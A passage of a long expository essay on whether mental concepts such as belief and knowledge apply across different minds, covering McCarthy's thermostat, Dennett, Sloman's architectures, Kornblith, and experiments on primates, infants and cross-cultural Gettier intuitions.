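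Williamson would add that probabilities must rest on evidence, and that a person's evidence is what they know. A defender of probability can reply that a machine could start from sensor readings and allow for the chance that each is wrong. Even then, the machine has to treat something as given, if only that the sensor displayed a certain number.

But a mind can treat a falsehood as settled and reason from it just as smoothly, so limited resources give it a reason to have something like firm belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. While the mind is reasoning, everything it has settled looks true to it, so it has little use for the difference between knowing and merely being sure. The difference becomes useful when the mind looks back at its own mistakes or has to decide which of its neighbours to trust, so a solitary alien might need it much less than a social one.

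## Thermostats, fleas and robots: whether mental concepts depend on architecture

A mind can review its own mistakes only if it can record what it believed and check it later. A thermostat can't do this, yet people say it thinks the room is cold. John McCarthy defended this way of talking in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, argued that our words for mental states assume a mind with particular parts, so a word that fits a person may not fit a thermostat or a flea. Both were asking when our mental concepts apply to something built differently from us.

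### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set two conditions for ascribing beliefs to machines. The ascription is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because engineers already understand thermostats without doing so. McCarthy chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

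A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room falls to 19, turns it off at 21, and leaves it alone in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. He denied that it understands the concept "too cold", because the sentence we use to describe its belief is in our language and not its own. On his view, we can therefore describe the thermostat's belief using a concept that the thermostat doesn't have.

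To stop people from ascribing whatever beliefs they like, he proposed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs at once. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. Choosing B amounts to listing everything the machine believes in each of its states. A good list:

- includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs on it;
- changes sensibly as new information comes in, and not too quickly;
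- is as consistent as possible;
- makes the machine's behaviour rational, given its goals;
- fits what the machine communicates, unless it is lying;
- is no longer than it has to be.

The last criterion explains why stones have no beliefs, since we don't need any to explain what a stone does. But it also seems to leave the thermostat with two beliefs instead of three. At 20 degrees the thermostat does nothing, and we can explain that equally well with or without the belief that the room is OK.

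McCarthy compared the search for a good list of beliefs to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers don't prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message. McCarthy described a second list for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and couldn't say which list was better.

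McCarthy found such talk useful when the heating in his own house made it too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Each explanation pointed to a different part of the system to check. Nothing in the system registered the failure, so McCarthy saw no reason to say the system knew it couldn't turn the water off.

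He would still say that a thermostat knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since that helps in repairing it. (Knowledge requires truth, however, so if its thermometer sticks, it may believe that the room is cold without knowing it.)

Some machines also have to ascribe knowledge to others. McCarthy's example is a trip-planning program that must work out what travel agents and airline computers know before it can decide whom to ask. This is an argument that machines need to have the concept of knowledge, but it applies only to those that depend on others for information. Much like Minsky, McCarthy also thought that a Martian would need intellectual structures like ours to solve similar problems. He thought human motives, however, have many accidental features that a Martian might lack.

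### Whether this makes belief too cheap

The philosopher John Searle considered the thermostat an excellent example of exaggerated claims about computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, ending with "it's just right in here". The serious objection is that if even a thermostat has beliefs, we learn very little about a machine by hearing that it has them. McCarthy could largely accept this, because he ascribed mental qualities one at a time and didn't treat a belief as proof of a mind.

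Daniel Dennett's view faces the same objection. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act on those beliefs and desires.

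Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasted two opinions about what this success means. A realist thinks that whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether they have style. Drawing on both views, Dennett held that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that we can detect it only by using the intentional stance and confirm it only by the success of our predictions.

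Dennett imagined a Martian able to predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of particles. A woman on the telephone hears that her husband is bringing his boss home and asks him to buy wine. A human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian would need a vast calculation to make the same prediction, and if it knew nothing of beliefs, the listener's success would look like magic to it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's explanation that human affairs contain patterns that assert themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", whatever path the particles take. Words such as "believe" and "want" describe these patterns.

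But we can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett's own example was a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that treating the lectern this way doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. A thermostat is a harder case. Dennett pointed out that its supposed beliefs are only loosely tied to heat, since the same mechanism can keep the water in a tank at a steady level if we swap the thermometer for a float. As an engineer adds more sensors and more ways of acting, the device's internal states fit fewer possible surroundings, until it becomes natural to say they represent one particular room. Dennett denied that there is any "magic moment" in this process when the device becomes a real believer.

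Some critics think he was too generous even with more complicated machines. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a commentary named after one of Dennett's books, suggests that it may be more productive to think of a chess computer as designed to simulate a player. McCarthy thought that the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. They couldn't represent the thought that a certain pawn was weak and that pressuring it might cramp the opponent. He believed this explained many of their weaknesses, so he thought it mattered exactly which beliefs we ascribe.

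Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single physical mechanism explains all of these actions and nothing else. They are united because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat's switch closes by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism alone unites those closings.

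This works for a single thermostat, but perhaps not for thermostats in general. McCarthy noted that the mechanism varies between kinds of thermostat, while the beliefs we ascribe stay much the same. One thermostat may use a metal strip that bends as it warms, and another an electronic sensor. A defender of Bennett could answer that all thermostats are designed to do the same job, and that we can already describe that job from the design stance without mentioning beliefs.

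### Sloman's three layers

McCarthy and Dennett asked how well an ascription works, while Sloman asked which parts a mind needs before a word can apply to it. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) argued that words such as "awareness" and "understanding" are *cluster concepts*. Each refers to a loose collection of abilities, and no subset of them is agreed to be necessary or sufficient. These abilities usually occur together in healthy adults, so the looseness causes no trouble in ordinary conversation. But if a stroke destroys only some of a patient's linguistic abilities, there may be no answer to whether the patient still understands language. Sloman thought it just as pointless to ask whether chimpanzees understand language.

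The abilities depend on the architecture. Sloman and his colleagues were exploring designs with at least three layers, which probably evolved at different times and which all run at once:

1. The *reactive* layer responds automatically when certain conditions occur.
2. The *deliberative* layer handles "what if" reasoning. It can represent situations that don't exist yet, compare them and form plans.
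3. The *meta-management* layer monitors and evaluates what goes on in the rest of the mind, and can partly redirect it.

Sloman worked out the consequences most fully for emotions. A simple fear response needs only the reactive layer. Apprehension and relief also need the deliberative layer, because they concern what might happen or might have happened. Grief and humiliation need all three layers, because in both the third layer partly loses control of attention. An animal without that layer therefore can't feel humiliated, even if it cowers.

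For knowledge, he gave less detail. He wrote that awareness in a flea and awareness in the chimpanzee it bites are very different, and his descriptions of the layers suggest how other words would change as well:

| | Flea (reactive layer only) | Chimpanzee (reactive and deliberative) | Adult human (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aware" | Warmth nearby triggers a jump | It can also consider where food will be later | She can also notice that she is afraid |
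| "Knows" | Its detectors are usually right about what is there now | It can combine stored facts in a plan | She can also ask how she came to believe something |
| "Realises it was wrong" | Nothing fits the phrase; one reaction replaces another | It drops a failed plan and updates its picture of the world | She recognises that her own belief was false and may trust its source less |

Suppose the flea jumps towards a warm lamp, finds no blood there, and then jumps towards a dog. Its behaviour has improved, but it needn't have compared the two jumps. A chimpanzee that carries a stick to a termite mound and finds the mound deserted can change its plan. It has learned something about the mound, but not necessarily anything about its earlier belief. A woman who finds a shop closed can think that she was sure it would be open but shouldn't have relied on an old website. Unlike the flea and the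 chimpanzee, she is using the difference between knowing something and merely being sure of it.

The table is simplified, because Sloman didn't say that chimpanzees lack the third layer. He suggested, with a question mark, that insects have only the first layer, and said that rats may lack the third. Whether apes understand what others know is a separate question. The older layers also keep working when a new one is added, so the woman still jumps at a loud noise before thinking about it.

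The layers create a problem for McCarthy's first condition. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to worry about the pipes freezing, or to remember that she left a window open. The same sentence about a thermostat supports neither expectation, so it doesn't seem to express the same information. McCarthy could reply that the two cases share some information, since in both we learn that something has registered the cold and will act to reduce it. But he would then need to say how much of the usual information an ascription can lose and still be legitimate.

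### One chemistry, many minds

Sloman compared his project to the discovery of what matter is made of. Once scientists understood atoms, they kept the concepts of iron, carbon and water but refined them, and added new ones such as isotopes. He expected a theory of mental architecture to do the same for "aware" and "know".

Sloman thought the comparison between matter and minds fails in one respect. There is only one physical world, with one underlying architecture, so it yields one family of concepts for kinds of matter. Minds have many architectures, and each yields its own family. If a computer has no file manager, we can't ask how well it protects its files. Likewise, Sloman wrote, we shouldn't expect the concepts we use for adult humans to fit a simple robot, a bat or a newborn baby. A baby probably can't wonder how long it has existed, because of the way it processes information.

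The contrast with chemistry may be less sharp than Sloman suggested. An iron bar has no pH, yet chemistry covers both iron and pH. Similarly, a general science of minds could include regret and explain why fleas can't feel it. Sloman's own plan to compare many possible designs seems to aim at such a science. His contrast holds only if minds lack a common set of basic parts like the protons, neutrons and electrons of atoms, and whether they do is still an open question.

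Sloman had put forward the wider programme in 1984, in the paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Ball (2022) quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* and reports Sloman's view that this space has many divisions and "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Sloman's later paper explains why we should expect jumps. Genes can't vary continuously, and structural changes come in whole steps, since a working program can't contain half of a conditional instruction.

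Dennett and Sloman therefore agree that no single line separates minds from everything else. Dennett sees no special moment at which a thermostat, improved step by step, becomes a believer. Sloman sees many definite changes, such as the addition of a planner, but no principled reason to call any one of them the start of understanding. He would prefer to give each set of abilities its own name. For example, researchers could define several types of pain by the architecture each requires and find out which types a newborn can have, instead of asking whether a newborn can feel pain.

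Dennett and Sloman disagree more seriously about two systems that behave alike but work differently inside, like the two programs that sort a list. If the intentional stance predicts both equally well, Dennett has no reason to describe their beliefs differently, but Sloman does, because most of what happens in a complex mind never shows in its behaviour. He admitted that this makes his theory hard to test. He is concerned with the architecture of a *virtual machine*, which exists at the level of software, as a word processor does. Neither behaviour nor the physical hardware reliably reveals this architecture.

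### Knowledge as a natural kind

"Knows" may be one mental word that doesn't depend on architecture in this way. In *Knowledge and its place in nature*, Kornblith (2002) argued that we should study knowledge scientifically, as part of the natural world. On his view, knowledge is a *natural kind*, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a concept of it, as gold did before there were people. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* describes this kind as requiring reliably produced true belief. He based his view on cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental abilities and how they use them.

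Course notes from Harvard University mention one of his examples, Carolyn Ristau's research on piping plovers. When a predator approaches the nest, a plover may lead it away by pretending to have a broken wing. The plover watches the predator and changes its behaviour if the predator doesn't follow. This is hard to describe without saying that the plover keeps track of where the predator is.

That may show only that plovers have beliefs. A plover that falsely believes a fox is following will behave just like one that knows it, and Kornblith accepted that belief is enough to explain what an individual animal does. But he thought we need knowledge to explain why a *species* has its abilities. Plovers can protect their nests because the ways they form beliefs usually produce true ones. If most of those beliefs were false, the displays would seldom save chicks, and natural selection wouldn't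 have preserved the abilities behind them.

If he is right, the many near alternatives to our concept of knowledge matter less than they seemed to. Chemists don't have to rely on intuition to distinguish gold from pyrite, even though the two look alike. Similarly, we could use animal research to find out which of the philosophers' definitions describes something real. Creatures with very different brains could also all have knowledge, because whether a state counts as knowledge would depend on how reliably it connects an animal with its surroundings.

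But natural selection doesn't always favour reliable beliefs. Suppose a ground-nesting bird flees at every rustle, and one rustle in twenty comes from a fox. If the bird believes each time that a fox is there, 95 per cent of these beliefs are false. Selection will still favour the habit if staying put when there is a fox harms the bird more than twenty times as much as fleeing does. Kornblith could say that the bird believes only that there *may* be a fox, which is reasonable to believe at any rustle. But if we can reword the belief until it comes out true, we learn little from its reliability.

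Another objection is that human knowledge may differ from animal knowledge even when people aren't reflecting on what they know. A woman who sees an empty key hook and knows at once that her husband has taken the car may be relying on forms of reasoning that need language. If so, ethologists and people who study human knowledge could be studying two different things that are both called knowledge.

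Sloman could accept most of Kornblith's account, since a concept can apply to many architectures without being very informative about any of them, as "alive" applies to both a bacterium and a whale. But Kornblith also holds that knowledge requires belief, and whether a creature has beliefs may depend on its architecture. On his account, a flea knows there is a warm body nearby only if a state that merely triggers a jump counts as a belief. McCarthy's criteria for belief are loose enough to include such a state, but Bennett's may not be.

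### A machine with some of the layers

Imagine a delivery robot with the first two layers but not the third. It brakes when a child steps out, and it plans its routes from a map. The map still shows a bridge that closed last week as open, so the robot plans a route across it, meets a barrier, marks the bridge as closed and finds another way. The map has been wrong about bridges ten times this year, but no part of the robot keeps track of these errors, so it relies on the map as much as before.

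McCarthy and Dennett could both say that the robot believed the bridge was open and now believes it is closed. This is useful because it predicts which route the robot will take next. Neither has much reason to say that the robot realised its belief was wrong, because anyone who took that literally would wrongly expect the robot to be more careful with the map in future.

More broadly, Sloman's account predicts that the robot should have trouble with everything that depends on monitoring its own thinking, such as noticing that it has made the same failed plan three times, though it may plan a new route as well as any human driver. If it monitored itself well, either his theory of the layers would be wrong or the robot would have a third layer that its designers hadn't recognised.

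On Kornblith's definition, the missing layer hardly matters. If the map and sensors are reliable enough and the robot has beliefs at all, it knows where most of the streets are. It never knew that the bridge was open, because the bridge was closed. It is less clear whether knowledge, as a kind that scientists identify by studying animals, includes anything that engineers built. Perhaps a robot's knowledge is like a diamond grown in a laboratory, which is a real diamond because it has the right structure. But if knowledge must come partly from natural selection, the robot has only something that closely resembles it.

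Machines could also acquire these abilities in a different order from animals. McCarthy thought introspection is in principle easier for a program than for a person because all of the program's memory can be inspected, although in 1979 programmers didn't yet know how to make much use of this. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) applies Sloman's idea to consciousness and allows that a machine might have some aspects of it but not others. Knowledge may divide in a similar way, which is a reason to sort knowers into several types, as the philosopher L. A. Paul has done. People who can check their own thinking can nearly always plan a journey too, but an operating system that checks its own code for damage every few minutes may be unable to plan anything.

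## Apes and infants: whether they track what others know

McCarthy's trip-planning program had to work out what travel agents knew because it depended on them for information. A low-ranking chimpanzee has a similar need to track what a dominant chimpanzee knows, since the dominant one is likely to take any food it has noticed. If the low-ranking chimpanzee does track this, it has the concept of knowledge, or something close to it, without having a word for it. This is a stronger claim than Kornblith's, which was only that piping plovers know things.

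In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues let pairs of chimpanzees compete for two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which it strongly preferred. *Vicarious representation*, a paper on social cognition, says that critics disputed the result but that researchers have since replicated it with adequate controls.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*. Since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one, most researchers have tested for it with false beliefs. If a chimpanzee expects a man to look for a banana where it really is, the chimpanzee may be relying only on its own knowledge. If it expects him to look where he wrongly thinks the banana is, it must be taking his point of view into account.

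Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021) that the emphasis on belief led researchers to neglect knowledge. They think representing what others know is more basic than representing what others believe, because it appears in more species, develops earlier in children and takes adults less time. This order fits Williamson's view of knowing as a basic state better than it fits the traditional account.

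### Four signs of tracking knowledge

To tell whether an animal is tracking knowledge and not something simpler, Phillips and colleagues look for four features.

Knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. An animal that tracks only knowledge can therefore credit others only with what it takes to be true itself. It needs one picture of the world and some record of which parts others share, whereas tracking false beliefs takes a second picture. Such an animal should have trouble predicting what mistaken people will do, and rhesus monkeys do. In a 2011 experiment, monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. They looked longer if she then reached into the wrong box, as animals tend to when something surprises them. But if the object had moved to the other box while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she chose, so they seemed to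 have no expectation about where she would reach.

Knowledge is more than true belief, so an animal that only checks whether someone else's picture of the world matches its own isn't tracking knowledge. Cases where someone is right by luck can show which of the two an animal is tracking. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2008) had chimpanzees compete for good food hidden in a container. The chimpanzees went for it more often when their competitor hadn't seen where it ended up, whether the experimenter had moved it elsewhere or had taken it out and put it straight back. In the second case the competitor was still right about where the food was, but the chimpanzees behaved as if it didn't know.

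*Actual Knowledge*, the reply by Phillips and colleagues to their critics, describes a similar finding in monkeys by Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019). An experimenter saw a piece of fruit go into one of two containers, and then a screen blocked her view. While she couldn't see, either the fruit briefly came out and went back in, or the container lifted off the fruit and came down again. Both times, everything ended up where she had last seen it. The monkeys still expected her to reach for the right place if the container had moved, but not if the fruit had.

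To represent that others know things it doesn't, an animal must do more than note which of the things it can see are also visible to others. In a 2009 experiment by Carla Krachun and colleagues, chimpanzees and bonobos saw a human competitor watch an experimenter hide food in one of two containers, but they couldn't see which one. The experimenter then swapped the containers in front of everyone. The apes preferred the container that the competitor reached for, as if they assumed she knew where the food was. They weren't blindly copying her, since they ignored her reach when they had seen for themselves that the food was in the other container.

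*Knowledge can come from more than one sense.* Rhesus monkeys will steal food from a person who can't see it, and also from one who can't hear them coming. Chimpanzees also take account of both sight and sound. This suggests that the animals are tracking more than lines of sight.

These experiments are good evidence that primates track something about other minds, but it may not be quite what people call knowledge. If you leave your keys in a drawer, and someone borrows them and puts them back while you are out, many people would say that you still know where they are. The monkeys' expectation disappeared in this kind of case. Phillips and colleagues treat such cases as Gettier cases, but the monkeys may simply be tracking a link between person and object, one that breaks whenever the object moves without the person seeing it.

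### False beliefs and where apes look

Chimpanzees and bonobos also failed a version of Krachun's experiment in which the competitor did not see the swap. They should have chosen the container she didn't reach for, as five-year-old children did. But choosing well while competing for food is demanding, so apes might understand more than their choices show.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked as they watched a person who was about to search for an object. The apes knew the object was no longer where he had last seen it, but they tended to look at that place before he acted, as though they expected him to search there.

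The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that simple features of the scene, such as eye-catching movements, had guided the apes' gaze. The researchers tested this by replacing the people with inanimate objects. The apes then made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct place.

Apes might still follow a rule about behaviour, such as "people go back to where they last faced an object", without any idea of what people believe. In a later experiment, some apes experienced a see-through barrier and others an opaque one, although the two looked identical from where the apes later sat. The apes then watched an actor go behind the barrier. He behaved the same way for both groups, but the apes' expectations of him depended on which barrier they had experienced. A rule about visible behaviour alone could not easily explain this.

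The method has fared worse with humans. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, noted that the apes had passed a test designed for infants. It is now unclear whether infants pass such tests. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated one of the best-known infant studies with 160 two-year-olds, with help from two of the original researchers. Even when the children didn't have to consider anyone's beliefs, only about half looked towards the right place.

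These failures don't refute the ape results, because a test that often fails to produce anticipatory looks can miss a real ability. But they mean we can't assume the test works in children and, on that basis, be confident about what the looks show in apes.

The evidence on whether monkeys understand beliefs is less settled than *Knowledge before Belief* suggested. That paper reported no sign that they do, and *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* describes macaques failing tests of this ability. But a team led by Hayashi reported in 2020 that macaques' gaze anticipated actions based on false beliefs, and Kano, Call and Krupenye defend the positive results for primates generally in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*.

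If they are right, some primates track both knowledge and belief. The order that Phillips and colleagues propose could still hold, because nobody has found an animal that tracks beliefs but not knowledge. In *Knowing, Believing, and Acting as if You Know*, Ninan suggests this may be because representing someone as believing something just is representing them as acting as if they knew it. A boy who wrongly believes that his chocolate is in the drawer looks there, just as he would if he knew it was there. On this view, no creature could have the concept of belief without the concept of knowledge. But the evidence also fits the view that tracking knowledge and tracking belief are separate abilities, one of which is harder to acquire.

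### Infants, children and adults

Infants show signs of tracking what others know from about six months. If infants of this age see a woman repeatedly reach for one object instead of another, they usually expect her to go on preferring it. They don't expect this if something blocked her view of the other object. At twelve months, infants will look for a toy in the box that an adult points to, even when they have no other way to tell where it is. They seem to treat the adult as knowing where the toy is when they themselves don't.

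Children can also answer questions about knowledge earlier than questions about false belief. Many three-year-olds can say whether a person who has or hasn't looked inside a closed box knows what is in it. Most children can't say where someone wrongly thinks an object is until they are at least four.

One possible reason is that attributing a false belief means holding two conflicting pictures of the world in mind, as Westra points out in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* A child may fully understand belief but find this conflict hard to manage, whichever concept is more basic.

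In reply, Phillips and colleagues point to cases of *true* belief that involve no conflict. In one story, a boy called Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, and puts it back in the red one. Children aged four to six can clearly represent knowledge, yet they often fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard. They behave much like the monkeys that saw the fruit come out and go back. But a child might also suspect a trick, since there seems little reason to mention the sister unless what she did makes a difference.

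A large recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that infants track knowledge early. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a collaboration between many laboratories, measured where people looked before someone acted. The 703 adults distinguished between a person who knew where something was and one who didn't. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, showed no such difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated simple actions. The earlier results, which mostly used other methods, still count, but finding no difference in a study this large makes it harder to call the early ability uncontroversial, as Phillips and colleagues do.

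The main evidence in adults comes from response times. Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked people to read about someone who had a true belief, no belief or a conflicting belief about a claim, then say as quickly as possible whether the person "knows" it or "thinks" it. They were faster to affirm or deny knowledge than to affirm or deny belief. The same was true in French, where the word for "think" is more common than the word for "know", so familiarity with the word doesn't explain the difference.

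If people always worked out what someone believes before deciding whether that person knows it, the answers about knowledge should have been slower. The result counts against this account of how people judge knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge can exist without belief. People usually recognise a dog faster than they classify it as a mammal, even though every dog is a mammal. *Actual Knowledge* also distinguishes the psychology of how people attribute knowledge from the philosophical question of what knowledge is.

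There is also some evidence that adults register what others can see even when it doesn't help them. In an experiment by Dana Samson and colleagues (2010), people had to say how many dots they could see on the walls of a room. They made more errors when a figure in the room could see a different number. Critics think the figure may just direct attention, as an arrow would. Phillips and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether such automatic responses have the four features of knowledge.

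### Knowledge, contact or nothing in particular

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on many of the ape experiments, agrees that tracking knowledge comes first, but only in a limited sense. He thinks apes and infants track *acquaintance*, as when we say that someone knows a person or a place. He thinks tracking propositional knowledge, which requires comparing someone else's picture of a situation with one's own, comes later, along with tracking belief. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) likewise answer the question in their title, *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, with "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge.

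*Actual Knowledge* gives two replies. One is that acquaintance can't explain how apes represent others as knowing things the apes themselves don't know, because an ape that has no idea whether there is fruit in a box can't note that someone has seen the fruit. This is a good point about cases where the ape doesn't know whether there is any fruit, but Krachun's apes knew there was food and just didn't know where it was. They could have noted that the competitor had seen the food.

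The other reply is that apes may not represent abstract propositions, about minds or anything else. If so, they can't attribute propositional knowledge, but only because they represent the world more simply, and their ability to attribute knowledge could still be the same one that people have. This is a reasonable defence of a shared ability, but it means giving up the claim that apes have the concept of propositional knowledge and accepting that they have, at most, a simpler, related concept.

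A separate objection is that primates may not understand ignorance. Alia Martin and Laurie Santos, who both later co-wrote *Knowledge before Belief*, argued in 2016 that primates might track only "awareness relations" between a person and a fact. On this account, an animal expects a person who is aware of a fact to act on it, but expects nothing in particular from a person who is unaware of it. An animal that understood ignorance should expect more, for instance that the ignorant person will search or make mistakes. The monkeys that looked equally long at both boxes fit the awareness account well.

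Townrow and Krupenye (2025) looked for positive evidence that apes track what others know in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. Each of three male bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second person, who would reveal the food if he could find it, sat behind a barrier that either had a window or was opaque. After the barrier was removed, he spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was, whether or not he had seen it hidden. Each bonobo had 24 trials with each type of barrier.

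The bonobos pointed faster and more often for the partner who hadn't seen. The odds of pointing for the one who had seen were 0.29 times as high (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.67). A bonobo that pointed in 12 of the 24 ignorance trials would therefore point in about 5 of the 24 knowledge trials, with a range of about 3 to 10 based on the interval. Catherine Crockford, who wasn't involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three bonobos" communicated more with the ignorant partner. She and her colleagues had earlier found that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when groupmates hadn't seen it.

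Santos was unconvinced, and in a letter titled *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) imagined a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window near the key to his chains. The prisoner would bang on the glass and point to the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. The bonobos might likewise have pointed in the ignorance trials because they had no idea what their partner would do, and kept still in the other trials because they knew their partner would find the food.

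Townrow and Krupenye tried to rule out a general habit of pointing by noting that the bonobos rarely pointed during practice. But the bonobos' partner had always seen the food in those sessions, so this doesn't show what a bonobo does when it has no idea what someone knows. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye accept that their experiment alone can't exclude the alternative. Both sides favour tests of whether apes expect anything specific of an ignorant person. For example, if a reward is in one of 50 places, an ape that understands ignorance should be surprised when someone who didn't see it hidden finds it on the first try.

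A third letter, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, cites larger samples and suggests that only humans spontaneously adapt communication to what others know. The bonobos were an unusual group that included Kanzi, then in his forties and famous for learning to communicate with people using symbols.

Negative results can also mislead. For decades, apes did badly at finding food that a helpful person pointed to. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, report that nine chimpanzees succeeded when name-calling and chimpanzee food calls accompanied the gesture, but failed without sounds to draw their attention. This suggests that some failures come from inattention rather than a missing concept, although following a gesture doesn't prove that a chimpanzee thinks the person *knows* anything.

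The disagreement about ignorance is partly about what counts as representing it. For Phillips and colleagues, an animal represents a rival as ignorant of one piece of food if it credits the rival with knowing about other pieces but not that one. Royka and Santos require the animal to have specific expectations about what an ignorant agent will do. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* casts doubt on the idea that failing to know something is a mental state. If it isn't, an animal could understand knowledge as a state of mind without having a matching idea of ignorance. But the animal still couldn't use its concept of knowledge in many of the ways people use theirs, such as to see that someone needs to be told something.

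### What tracking knowledge is for

Tracking what others know seems a poor way to predict their behaviour. It doesn't show what a mistaken rival will do, and if you don't know which box holds a toy, realising that someone else knows doesn't tell you where they will look. Phillips and colleagues therefore propose that this ability evolved mainly for learning from others, since someone who knows where the toy is can help you find it more reliably than someone who merely has a belief about it. They also suggest that it supports human culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last.

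Several commentators replied that culture of this kind needs an understanding of belief. One of them, Richardson, pointed out that if other primates can also track knowledge, that ability can't explain why only people have built up so much culture. *Actual Knowledge* accepts this and suggests that language and abstract thought explain the difference. It still holds that learners mainly need to track who knows things. That is plausible for a child learning the names of animals, but a teacher who wants to correct a pupil's mistake has to work out what the pupil wrongly believes.

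### Shared ancestry and independent origin

If people, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys all track something like knowledge, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor, which Townrow and Krupenye date to about 30 million years ago. The three species would then count as one case, and the similarity between them wouldn't be evidence that separate lineages had converged on the ability.

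The primate evidence is still useful even if the ability was inherited from a common ancestor. Monkeys have no language, so if they track what others know, a mind can have at least a simple concept of knowing without words. The ability has presumably also been useful, since otherwise some of these lineages might have lost it. But primates have similar brains, and many live in groups and compete for food, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds with a different design or way of life. Townrow and Krupenye suggest that the concept may differ even among primates, with apes tracking more kinds of mental state than monkeys, and only people handling complicated cases such as Gettier's.

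The order in which children develop these abilities doesn't settle the order in which the abilities evolved either. Veit makes this point in *The evolution of knowledge during the Cambrian explosion* and argues that tracking others' knowledge is far older than primates. He dates it to roughly 541 million years ago, when predators and prey with good senses began to evolve in response to one another and it became important for an animal to tell whether another had seen it. He cites the eye-like spots on butterflies' wings, which may make predators think they have been seen. Veit calls his account speculative, and a bird could flinch from such spots by reflex, without any idea of what another animal knows.

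Corvids (the crow family) could provide a better test, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. If that common ancestor couldn't track knowledge but both corvids and apes can, the ability evolved at least twice. So far the evidence is thin. *Crossing the Rubicon* mentions that ravens may understand what unseen birds can see, but an animal can track what others see without tracking what they know. *Actual Knowledge* lists corvids, dogs and octopuses among the animals that researchers should study next.

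Researchers could start by repeating the experiment with the moving fruit and the moving container, and by testing whether ravens combine sight and hearing. They would also need to test more distant relatives of both groups, since finding the same ability in lizards and fish would suggest a single ancient origin. Ravens, too, are social animals, and they hide food from thieves, so even a clear success in ravens would be better evidence of how those pressures shape minds than of what every mind must have.

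## Speakers of different languages: whether all people share one concept of knowledge

The claim that every capable mind has the same concept of knowledge can be tested sooner in people than in ravens, though ravens may one day show whether a very different brain can track knowledge. If speakers of different languages have deeply different concepts of knowledge, the claim is false. Agreement among them would be weaker evidence, because people everywhere have similar brains, a shared ancestry and much the same way of life.

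### Bob and the Buick

In 2001 the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported a survey of students at Rutgers University. The survey used a Gettier case, a story in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In this one, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or merely believes it.

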